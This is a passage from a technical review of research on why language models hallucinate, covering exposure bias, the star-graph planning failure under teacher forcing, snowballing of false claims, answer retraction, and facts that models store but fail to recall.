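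A model's familiarity with the kind of text being tested also matters. The model in He and colleagues' main experiments was trained on the same collection of Wikipedia articles used for the test, whereas Arora and colleagues used GPT-2 without training it on their test collection. Wang and Sennrich found few hallucinations until they changed the subject matter. These results fit Schmidt's view that the underlying problem is generalisation. How well a model continues from its own text can depend on how closely that text resembles its training data.

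*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (Shen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger version of the claim, that teacher forcing leads to "cascading hallucinations" and that a model outside familiar contexts inevitably degenerates into hallucination. It cites earlier papers for the theory, including the one by Arora and colleagues. These experiments don't support "inevitably", since models partly recovered even from openings with all the words shuffled. However, a model can recover fluency without returning to the facts, and only the translation study counted hallucinations.

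### When the answer gives itself away

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to predict the next token well from real text. The argument about accumulating errors assumes that the model has already learned this.

Their example is a puzzle about a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a centre. Suppose that the centre is 7 and the arms are

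7 → 3 → 9 → 4 → 2

7 → 5 → 1 → 8 → 6

The prompt lists the links in random order (9–4, 7–5, 8–6, 3–9, 5–1, 7–3, 4–2, 1–8), and the task is to find the path from 7 to 6. The answer is 7, 5, 1, 8, 6. A person can solve this easily by starting at 6 and working backwards, because only one link leads into each number.

With teacher forcing, the model receives "7, 5" when it has to predict 1, so it only needs to find the link that starts with 5. It can predict 8 and then 6 the same way, without using the destination. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the *Clever Hans cheat*, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's movements.

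The cheat doesn't work for the first step, because both 3 and 5 follow 7. To choose correctly, the model has to work back from 6 through 8 and 1 to 5. It could have learned this procedure from the whole path, but once it can predict the later numbers by cheating, it can learn the procedure only from the first step. A procedure that is nearly right still gives the wrong first number, so the model gets little indication that it is getting closer. If it had ten possible operations for each of the three backward steps, it would have to search 1,000 combinations.

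The researchers trained several models on 200,000 puzzles. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, the largest of them, solved new puzzles of the same size when each arm had five numbers, including the centre:

| Training method | 2 arms | 5 arms | 10 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 48.9% | 19.4% | 10.3% |
| First step only | 50.2% | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Earlier answer tokens hidden | 99.9% | 99.0% | 97.8% |
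| Path written backwards | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The model trained with teacher forcing did no better than picking an arm at random, even though it had learned its training puzzles perfectly. When the researchers gave it a random first step, it followed that arm to the end almost every time, whether or not it led to the destination.

Hiding the earlier answer tokens removed the cheat, and the model learned the task. This worked less reliably than it appears from the table: it failed with 20 arms or 20 numbers per arm, and mostly failed with smaller models. Writing the path backwards worked in many more cases, because each number then follows from the one before it.

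The model goes wrong at the first step and then follows the wrong arm perfectly, so accumulating errors cannot explain this failure. Checking for later mistakes would not help, because the model has never learned which arm to choose.

Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with stories. An author may decide early that a traitor is really a double agent, but reveal it only near the end. A model trained with teacher forcing can predict the revelation from the earlier chapters without learning that the author planned those chapters around it. They did not test this, and they acknowledge the failure may not extend to ordinary text. In a test on three-digit addition, hiding the earlier digits of the answer did help the model learn from fewer examples.

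### Is teacher forcing really to blame?

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that small changes make the puzzle learnable with ordinary teacher forcing. In one version, the prompt gives a random number on the correct arm instead of always giving the last one. If that number is 5, the first step is obvious, and if it is 1, the model has to work back only one step. The model can learn the full procedure gradually from these easier cases.

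This version still allows the cheat, so Frydenlund concludes that the cheat is not the only cause of the failure. The original puzzles also lack easier cases that teach the individual steps. Mixing puzzles of different sizes helped because it supplied such cases. Frydenlund argues that more complex tasks are unlikely to suffer as badly, since small changes are enough to avoid the problem.

This reply has limits. Frydenlund tested small models on graphs with at most five arms, and every method became less reliable as the graphs grew. With the original experiment's fixed training set and format, naming a random number on the arm succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that next-token models still struggle in the original set-up.

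*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) gives some support to the original explanation. Its binary trees branch along the correct path, so the previous number no longer determines the next one. Next-token training stayed at 50% on star graphs but began to succeed on these trees. Training the model to predict several tokens ahead worked better. However, each branch in a tree is a smaller version of the same puzzle, so this result also fits Frydenlund's explanation.

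*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* reports comparisons in which several methods that add predictions of later tokens made models worse at predicting the next token.

The result also changes when the model has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual links of one very large star graph and on complete paths to some of its end points. The models then found paths to other end points, although the prompt no longer listed any links. Nagarajan also co-wrote the paper that introduced the puzzle.

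Noroozizadeh and colleagues explain this success by how the network represents each number. Numbers close together in the graph get similar representations, even if they never appear side by side in training, so the model can find a path without looking up every link. The failure on star graphs given in the prompt therefore does not necessarily extend to facts stored in the weights. The researchers add that storing facts this way may itself lead a model to invent associations.

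### Training on the model's own answers

Today's assistants learn from their own answers as well as from real text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Researchers call this *on-policy* training when the answers come from the current version of the model. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice at continuing from its own text.

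If exposure bias were the main cause of hallucination, this training should remove most hallucinations. But the commercial assistants that Hu and colleagues tested on pairs of similar scientists still made errors. This is only weak evidence about exposure bias in long answers, because the questions asked for a choice between two names, which leaves little room for an early error to cause a later one. Developers may also have used little reinforcement learning on facts of this type.

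Even a large improvement after reinforcement learning would not prove that exposure bias had caused the earlier errors. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows why with an artificial task in which a model multiplies a series of 1s and −1s. Some training answers include every step, and others give only the result. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and trains on the correct ones. The loss in that round equals ordinary next-token loss on a different mixture of long and short answers.

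Suppose that 10% of the model's answers show the steps and are all correct, while the other 90% give only a result and are right half the time. Keeping only the correct answers leaves 10 with steps for every 45 without, so the share with steps rises from 10% to about 18%. The model improves because it is trained on a larger share of worked solutions, not because it learns to recover from its own mistakes.

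To isolate exposure bias, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions with the same loss, one on its own answers and the other on answers by a different writer. Both sets of answers would have the same quality and level of detail. The researchers would then ask both copies for long factual answers and count correct statements, false statements and abstentions separately. Wang and Sennrich used minimum risk training, an early form of on-policy training, but this did not isolate exposure bias because they also changed the loss.

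Reinforcement learning might not solve the star-graph problem by itself either. With two arms, a reward for the correct path indicates only whether the model's first step was right. The model received the same information in the "first step only" experiment, where its accuracy stayed at 50%. Writing out the path backwards before answering would solve the puzzle. Frydenlund found that models learned this easily from training examples that demonstrated it, but did not discover the backward order on their own when they could list the numbers on the arm in any order first.

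## Does one false statement make the next more likely?

If an assistant wrongly writes that Ada Lindqvist was born in Stockholm, it may then name a Stockholm school she never attended. Researchers call this *snowballing*, where an early false statement leads to further ones that the model would not otherwise have made. Exposure bias is one possible cause.

### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 three types of yes-or-no question, with 500 of each:

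- Is this number prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- Has this US state ever had a senator who attended this college? (The answer was always no.)
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can a passenger get from this city to that one? (The answer was always no.)

To justify a wrong answer, the model has to make a specific false claim, such as a factorisation, a senator's name or a flight that isn't on the list. The researchers could then ask the model about that claim in a new conversation.

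GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and GPT-3.5 about 98%. A Transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, too little to solve the harder prime and flight questions, so the first word is sometimes wrong. The explanation that follows has to fit that answer. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor of 9,677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

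GPT-3.5 answered 60% of the questions wrongly, and GPT-4 answered 83% wrongly. In new conversations, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its own false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87%. The conference version of the paper (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2024) added Llama 2 70B, which identified 94% of its own false claims.

A tendency to say "no" could also explain the result for prime numbers, because "no" is the wrong answer to the original question but the right answer to the question about factors. It cannot explain the results for senators and flights, where the model first said "yes" and later rejected its own evidence.

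Having models reason before they answer gives better evidence about whether the opening word causes the false claim that follows. A model's later recognition that the claim is false does not prove that it does. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4% and GPT-3.5's from 60% to 9%, but Llama 2's stayed at about 67%. The instruction worked poorly when one question contained three problems, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 again wrong more than half the time. More random sampling did not help any of the models.

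### Planting mistakes in the conversation

Those experiments did not control how many mistakes the model had already made. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) controlled this number in a simple adding task. The prompt assigns a number to each word in a set of five-letter words. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. If "apple" is 14 and "grape" is −3, the correct totals after those two words are 14 and 11.

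The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns wrong. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but their accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. The formula (1 − ε)ⁿ, which assumes a constant error rate, would therefore be too optimistic here.

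A model may do worse late in a conversation because of the conversation's length or because of its own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, so length alone had some effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*.

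Larger models were more accurate over long histories. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with over 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the researchers planted more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of language models' useful ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, so they may also learn to get the task wrong from a history full of wrong totals.

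The Qwen3 "thinking" models, which reinforcement learning has trained to reason at length before answering, did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to give correct answers instead of likely continuations. Or the models may have worked out each turn afresh, because the system removes their earlier reasoning from the conversation and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers.

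Asking an ordinary model to write out its steps did not stop planted errors from lowering its accuracy. Asking models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because the checks used up space in the context and contained mistakes. Removing older turns from the context helped, but this only works for tasks that do not depend on those turns.

The adding task doesn't require the model to recall facts from its weights, so it can't show how often snowballing occurs in a biography or a medical answer. The researchers also read records of failed attempts by AI agents on three more realistic benchmarks, and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as mistakes is often subjective.

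### Measuring disagreement with a stronger model

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, a preprint from July 2026, studied long factual answers and argued that larger models snowball more. The analysis compares each model with a stronger one, usually the largest from the same family. For each possible next token x, let p_M(x) be the model's probability and p_O(x) the stronger model's. Their disagreement is

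δ(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_O(x)

The average of δ, weighted by the model's own probabilities, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. As for any quantity, the average square is the squared average plus the variance:

E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var[δ]

Chakrabarti calls the average disagreement "bias" and its variance "risk". Suppose the model gives Stockholm 60% and Falun 40%, while the stronger model gives them 30% and 70%. The disagreement is 0.69 for Stockholm and −0.56 for Falun. The average is 0.19, so the squared bias is about 0.04. The variance is about 0.38, or roughly 91% of the sum of the two.

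The variance made up 31% of the total for Qwen3-1.7B and 49% for Qwen3-14B when each was compared with the stronger Qwen3-32B. Chakrabarti interprets this as risk playing a greater role in larger models, but the variance and the squared bias both shrank, and the squared bias shrank faster. The mathematics alone would produce this pattern. When two distributions are already close, the average disagreement is about half the variance, so its square is much smaller. If every disagreement halves, the variance falls to about a quarter and the squared bias to about a sixteenth. The variance's share therefore tends to rise as a model becomes more like the one it is compared with, whether or not it snowballs more.

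The disagreement also doesn't directly measure error, because the stronger model can be wrong, so Chakrabarti had Claude check individual claims with web searches. After the first unsupported claim in an answer, the model's own uncertainty fell back within about one token, while the spread in disagreement took three to five tokens to fall by half. This matters for error detectors such as *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly. Its scores were about 30% lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first one in a run.

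### Do larger models snowball more?

Chakrabarti also compared how often a claim was false after a true claim and after a false one. The following figures are for answers that contained at least one of each, to reduce the effect of topics on which a model got everything right or everything wrong:

| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
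| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The ratio rises with size, but mainly because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. The difference between the two rates is 20 or 21 percentage points for each of the three larger models. Qwen3-8B was less likely to make a false claim after a false one than Qwen3-0.6B was after a true one.

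The table doesn't show that the first false claim caused the second. Neighbouring claims are often about the same thing, so a model that has learned little about Lindqvist's schooling may get both her school and her teacher wrong, even if neither error affects the other. The ratio's rise with model size depends on the decoding method. In a smaller test with greedy decoding, the ratio was 2.14 for Qwen3-4B but 1.66 for Qwen3-8B.

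The claim that "bigger language models are less reliable" rests largely on a measure called *degradation*, the relative rise in the share of false claims from the start of an answer to its end. The next table shows the results for biographies from FActScore, a benchmark that checks each fact separately. The last two columns are calculated from Chakrabarti's published estimates:

| Model | False at the start | Degradation | False at the end | Increase in the odds |
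|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90% | 6% | 95% | 2.3 times |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 39% | 92% | 5.9 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 63% | 69% | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 16% | 127% | 36% | 3.0 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 14% | 230% | 45% | 5.2 times |

The abstract reports that degradation grows up to 39-fold, the ratio of 230% to 6% before rounding. But a model whose statements are already 90% false at the start of an answer can hardly get worse. Qwen3-32B gets much worse over the course of an answer but is still far more accurate at the end than Qwen3-1.7B is at the start. The odds, which have no such ceiling, do not rise steadily with model size.

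However, larger models did not always make a smaller share of false claims at the end of an answer. On WildHallucinations, a benchmark about people and things that users had asked chatbots about, the same calculation gives 85% false claims at the end for Qwen3-32B and 70% for Qwen3-14B. Claims counted as false if they were missing from a small collection of web pages, so some may have been true.

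False statements may become more frequent over the course of an answer even without snowballing. A biography, for example, may begin with well-known facts, such as a person's profession, and move on to details that a model is less likely to have learned. To distinguish this effect from snowballing, researchers could ask for the same facts in different orders.

### Intervening after an error

Chakrabarti's most direct evidence comes from changing the probabilities while a model writes. At certain points, the system replaces them with

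q(x) ∝ p_M(x) · exp[−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x)]

Here μ is the average disagreement at that point. The first term in the brackets reduces the probability of tokens whose disagreement is far from this average, and λ sets how strongly. The second term keeps the average at μ. The system intervenes when the stronger model favours a token to which the smaller one gives unusually low probability, and each intervention covers two tokens.

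In the rest of the answer, the share of false claims fell from 61% to 39% for OLMo-3-7B, a relative reduction of 35%, and from 46% to 12% for Llama-3.2-3B, a relative reduction of 74%. These were the smallest and largest relative reductions among six models. The answers stayed about the same length and contained a similar number of claims.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. Chakrabarti tried several settings and reported the best one for each model, and the tests of the Qwen and OLMo models used only about 20 answers each. No person checked Claude's labels. The paper has a single author and covers only open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all with extended reasoning turned off. Reasoning removed self-conditioning in the adding task, so the results may not apply to assistants that reason before they answer.

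A more basic problem is that the stronger model may have passed on knowledge. To prevent this, Chakrabarti designed the formula to keep the average disagreement fixed and to suppress tokens that the stronger model greatly prefers as well as those it rejects. But the stronger model still determines when to intervene and which tokens become less likely, and those choices can carry information about the right answer even if the average is fixed. Repeating the test with a reference model that knows no more than the model writing the answer would help show whether this happened. Chakrabarti describes the reductions as an upper limit, since a developer with a stronger model could use it to answer the question.

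In a second test, the system intervened only between one false claim and the next, which prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the test used only answers whose second claim had been false, so almost any change in wording could have made some of those claims true. In the table of consecutive claims, only half of Qwen3-8B's claims after a false one were also false. Resampling its second claim might therefore have removed up to half of the errors, while the intervention removed 33% to 39%. This comparison is rough because the two samples differ, but the test needed a control with a harmless random change.

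### Does snowballing come from training or from writing in sequence?

Snowballing depends on both training and decoding, the process of picking tokens one after another. Decoding puts the false statement into the context, but the model's weights, which are set by training, determine how it continues from there. Chakrabarti therefore goes too far in attributing snowballing to decoding and not to training on the grounds that the intervention reduced false claims without changing the weights.

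Zhang and colleagues suspect that the training text is partly responsible. People usually correct their mistakes before publishing, so a model trained on finished documents sees few examples of a writer making a claim and then taking it back. Zhang and colleagues also consider exposure bias a likely cause.

Another possibility is that the model may be continuing the text as it was trained to. If a real biography says that someone was born in Stockholm, the next sentences are more likely to mention Stockholm schools. Similarly, a document with one invented detail probably contains others, so a model that predicts such text well should assign a higher probability to further false statements after the first. Sun and colleagues describe something similar in terms of associations, with wrong answers that accumulate in the context strengthening the context's link to the false output.

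If snowballing happens because the model's own mistakes are unfamiliar to it, larger models should snowball less, since they tend to generalise better. Better prediction may not help if the cause is instead that the model follows the context too closely. The results with planted errors in the adding task favour the second explanation, at least for models that answer without reasoning first.

### Why models rarely take back an answer

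A model could keep one false statement from leading to more by admitting its mistake. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) tested how often three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters do this without being asked. They used questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City". If a model answered "Hillary Clinton", they asked it separately where she was born. They kept the wrong answers that the model's own replies contradicted, put each one back after the original question and let the model continue.

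On questions of this type, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 26% of its wrong answers, OLMo 2 7B 13% and Qwen2.5 7B 11%. When asked to name a child of a celebrity's little-known parent, the models retracted between 1.5% and 15% of their wrong answers. Most of the retractions were justified, so the models were not retracting at random.

Llama sometimes failed to retract a wrong answer because it stopped too early. On questions about people's birthplaces and professions, it ended its response immediately after the answer 74% of the time. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, forcing it to continue, it retracted 57% of its wrong answers instead of 26%. The same change made no difference for the questions about celebrities' children.

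Yang and Jia looked for a cause inside the network. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to unrelated trivia questions, using the model's internal state just after each answer. They call the classifier's score the model's "belief". On the models' own answers, the score predicted correctness poorly but predicted well whether the model would retract the answer. The internal state after "Hillary Clinton" could therefore resemble the state after a correct answer, even though the model gave her real birthplace when asked directly.

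The researchers then calculated the average difference between the models' internal states after correct and incorrect trivia answers, and added or subtracted it at the last token of a new answer. Shifting the state towards "incorrect" made the models retract more than 70% of all answers, including correct ones. Shifting it towards "correct" almost eliminated retractions. This is good evidence that the state at that moment affects what the model does next, although "belief" is only a label for a direction in the network's activity.

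Training can change this behaviour. Yang and Jia fine-tuned Llama on examples in which "is the correct answer" followed correct answers and "is not the correct answer" followed wrong ones. On new questions of the same types, the model retracted 85% of its wrong answers about birthplaces and professions, and 90% of those about celebrities' children. On the birthplace and profession questions, the share of retractions that were justified fell from 90% to 78%, so the model also retracted more correct answers. The original classifier's scores now matched the truth more closely, which suggests the model had learned more than a new phrase. Yang and Jia left out reasoning models, which often retract statements while working towards an answer.

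## Is the fact missing from the model, or stored and not recalled?

When asked for a politician born in a particular city, Yang and Jia's models sometimes named one born elsewhere, although they gave that politician's real birthplace when asked for it directly. This is a recall failure, because the model had stored the fact but did not use it. In an encoding failure, the model answers wrongly because its weights do not hold the right answer. A user cannot tell the two apart, since both produce a plausible falsehood.

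To tell whether a fact is missing or stored but not recalled, researchers need evidence about the weights that does not depend on the question the model got wrong. They can recreate the text in which the model probably learned the fact, supply part of the answer, or examine the network's internal state.

### Recreating the original text

Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is very probably in the models' training data. One is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, the researchers gave it the start of the article, up to the words "along with bassist", and had it continue. In a second version, they gave it the same text and then asked for the bassist's name. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model, without reasoning first, got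 it right more than half the time in at least one version.

Four further questions test recall, without the article. Two ask who the bassist was, and two name him and ask for the band. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other sounds more like a user. A model *knows* the fact only if it gets all four right more than half the time. Each model answered every question eight times, and the score for a question q is

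g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers)

The score leaves out refusals and partly correct answers, so low scores come from false answers and not from "I don't know".

Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts, wrote the questions and used Google Search to find and discard ambiguous ones. The researchers then read every fact on which four strong models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 faulty ones.

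### What the models encoded but could not recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from the Gemini, GPT and Gemma families. The table shows six of them, with each figure a percentage of the benchmark's facts:

| Model | Not encoded | Known without reasoning | Known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
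| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100% because models occasionally failed the encoding test but answered correctly after reasoning. GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 98%. Without reasoning, however, GPT-5 failed to recall about 34% of the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%.

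GPT-5 counts as knowing a fact only if it passes all four questions about it, which it did for 65% of the facts it had encoded. It passed both questions in the article's direction for 83% of them and both reversed questions for 74%, so the 65% figure does not mean that it answers a third of such questions wrongly.

Calderon and colleagues conclude that larger models store more facts but do not necessarily recall them better. In the Gemma family, the share of facts that were encoded but not known rose from 13% in the smallest model to about 32% in the largest. But the larger models had also encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall improved considerably with size, from 6% in the 1B model to 24% in the 4B model and 47% in the 27B model.

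### Rare facts and reversed questions

Models are less accurate on facts that appear rarely in training. Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that in strong models, most of this difference now comes from recall. Calderon and colleagues compared the fifth of facts from the most-viewed articles with the fifth from the least-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the less popular ones. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and 63.3% of the others. The gap in encoding was much larger for the smallest Gemma models.

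Even the least-viewed facts in this benchmark appear in Wikipedia. Ada Lindqvist's birthplace, mentioned once in a parish history, is far more obscure, and the benchmark does not measure how many such facts a model encodes.

Reversed questions were harder for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers offered four possible answers to choose from, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions.

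### How much does reasoning recover?

In models trained to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts that had failed the encoding test. Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones, and reduced GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

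More varied answers cannot explain this, because the models gave the right answer more consistently. By contrast, Gemma models that were only told to think step by step were more likely to give the right answer at least once, but gave it less reliably.

None of these facts requires a chain of deductions, so it is not obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The filler contains no information about the answer, so the extra correct answers had to come from the weights. A single "Let me think." helped less, which suggests that the model used the extra tokens for more computation.

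Real reasoning worked better than filler. The researchers extracted the related facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed statements that gave the answer away, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning turned off. This short list recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. Recalling related facts apparently gives the model some of the context that the question alone lacks.

### Can the encoding test mistake a guess for knowledge?

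The encoding test supplies about 100 words of context, and a model may complete the last sentence from general knowledge without having stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues told Gemini to reject easy cases, such as completing "based in Johannesburg" with "South Africa", but some of the remaining answers are easier to guess than others. The name of the wall around a church in Ollur, the Elephant Wall, is harder to guess than the name of the existing highway that became most of US 1. A model that knows US 1 follows the east coast might well guess the Atlantic Highway.

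Researchers could measure guessing by testing models on facts they could not have seen. They could use articles written after training ended, or invent similar ones, and count how often the models complete them correctly. Calderon and colleagues report no such control.

A small amount of guessing would affect some of the conclusions. With reasoning, GPT-5 had 12.2% of facts encoded but not known and 4.0% not encoded. These two categories would be equal if it had guessed correctly on slightly more than 4% of the benchmark's facts in the encoding test and then missed the questions about them. Without reasoning, correct guesses would have to account for about 14% of all facts to make the categories equal. The claim that most of GPT-5's errors are recall failures is therefore much safer for its errors without reasoning than for those that remain with reasoning.

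Some evidence suggests that guessing is not widespread. Gemma 3 1B passed the test for only 14% of facts when given the same context, although a stronger model would guess better. The difference in how much reasoning helps also suggests that the test measures more than guessing, but this is not decisive, because a fact that is easy to guess from an article may also be easy to work out by reasoning.

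A model may also fail the test despite having stored the fact, because it can continue the article in an unexpected way.

### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave models much less help, starting each response with the first token of the correct answer and letting the model finish it. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random first token made every model less accurate, so the benefit did not come merely from being given a first token.

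The cue also contains part of the answer. If the cue were "Fal", a model that had learned the names of Swedish towns but had never stored Lindqvist's birthplace could choose between Falun, Falkenberg and Falköping. Sok and colleagues therefore call errors that a cue corrects "cue-recoverable" and do not treat the corrected answer as proof that the model had stored the fact.

To separate what the model knew from what the cue told it, they compared correct first tokens with wrong ones that fit the same type of answer and that the model had considered equally likely. The models continued the correct ones more confidently. For most of the errors that the cue corrected, the models also reached the right answer without the cue in some of their attempts with reasoning. Both results suggest that many of these answers were stored in the weights.

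The cue worked more often when the model had ranked the right token near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors in which that token had ranked second to fifth, but under a third of those in which it had ranked below the top thousand.

### Finding the answer in the internal state

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for answers that a model almost never produces. They pair each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One score is the probability that the model gives an answer, and another comes from a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state after the question and answer. If the classifier ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on the model's output probabilities, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

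One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus from Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1%. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three pairs. When the researchers asked the model whether each answer was true and scored it by the probability of "True", the correct answer ranked higher in five. The classifier ranked it higher in all eight.

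Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, the classifier found 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score did. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

For 56% of the questions, 1,000 attempts produced only wrong answers. When the researchers added the correct answer to the list, the classifier ranked it first for 9% of all questions. Drawing more answers from these models would therefore be an inefficient way to recover such facts. Choosing the classifier's top-ranked answer from 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list.

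*Inside-Out* kept the test facts out of the classifier's training data, so the classifier could not have learned the answers there. But a classifier can pick up information that the model does not use when it writes. *Inside-Out* also tested only one wording of each question. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that classifiers of this kind become less accurate after superficial changes to how a statement is presented, even for models that usually answer correctly. A high score on one wording is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem that the model stores the fact robustly.

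### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model can also fail on a fact that it normally recalls. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each question six times. They treated a fact as known if all six answers were right and as unknown if none were, and left out the rest. They then asked the known questions again with a different prompt.

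Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong. The rate was highest when the prompt contained three other questions with false answers, which is similar to snowballing. But some errors appeared even when the prompt only asked for factual and precise answers. With such a prompt, Mistral 7B placed the Java Trench in the Pacific Ocean, although it had previously placed it correctly in the Indian Ocean.

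Adding an instruction to be accurate "regardless of any issues in the text" corrected 9 to 51% of the errors on known facts, but only 1 to 3% of those on unknown ones. Simhi and colleagues conclude that a model lacking a fact needs an outside source or should decline to answer. The difference partly reflects how they chose the questions, because the models had already answered the "known" ones correctly and failed the "unknown" ones in six attempts. The "unknown" group may also contain recall failures, since the models in *Inside-Out* failed in 1,000 attempts to produce some answers that a classifier could pick out.

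A model can get a known fact wrong with high confidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) measured confidence using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors on known facts fell on the confident side of the threshold.

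When the researchers used two different prompts, one written in a child's voice and one about students taking a test, the same confident errors recurred much more often than in random selections of errors, so chance does not explain them well. With confidence measured by first-token probability, the overlap for Llama on trivia questions was 27%, compared with about 4% for random selections. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were more confident in their errors than base models. About a fifth of the base Mistral model's errors on known facts had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-tuned version's had at least 0.9.

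*HACK* (Simhi et al., 2025) later proposed classifying hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and how certain it is of its answer. A detector that looks for uncertainty misses confident errors, including those on questions the model could have answered correctly.

### The reversal curse

Models recall some facts poorly partly because of the direction in which they learned them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". They fine-tuned models on facts about invented celebrities. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), some statements always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others always put the description first. When a prompt gave the description of someone whose name had always come first, the models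 were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

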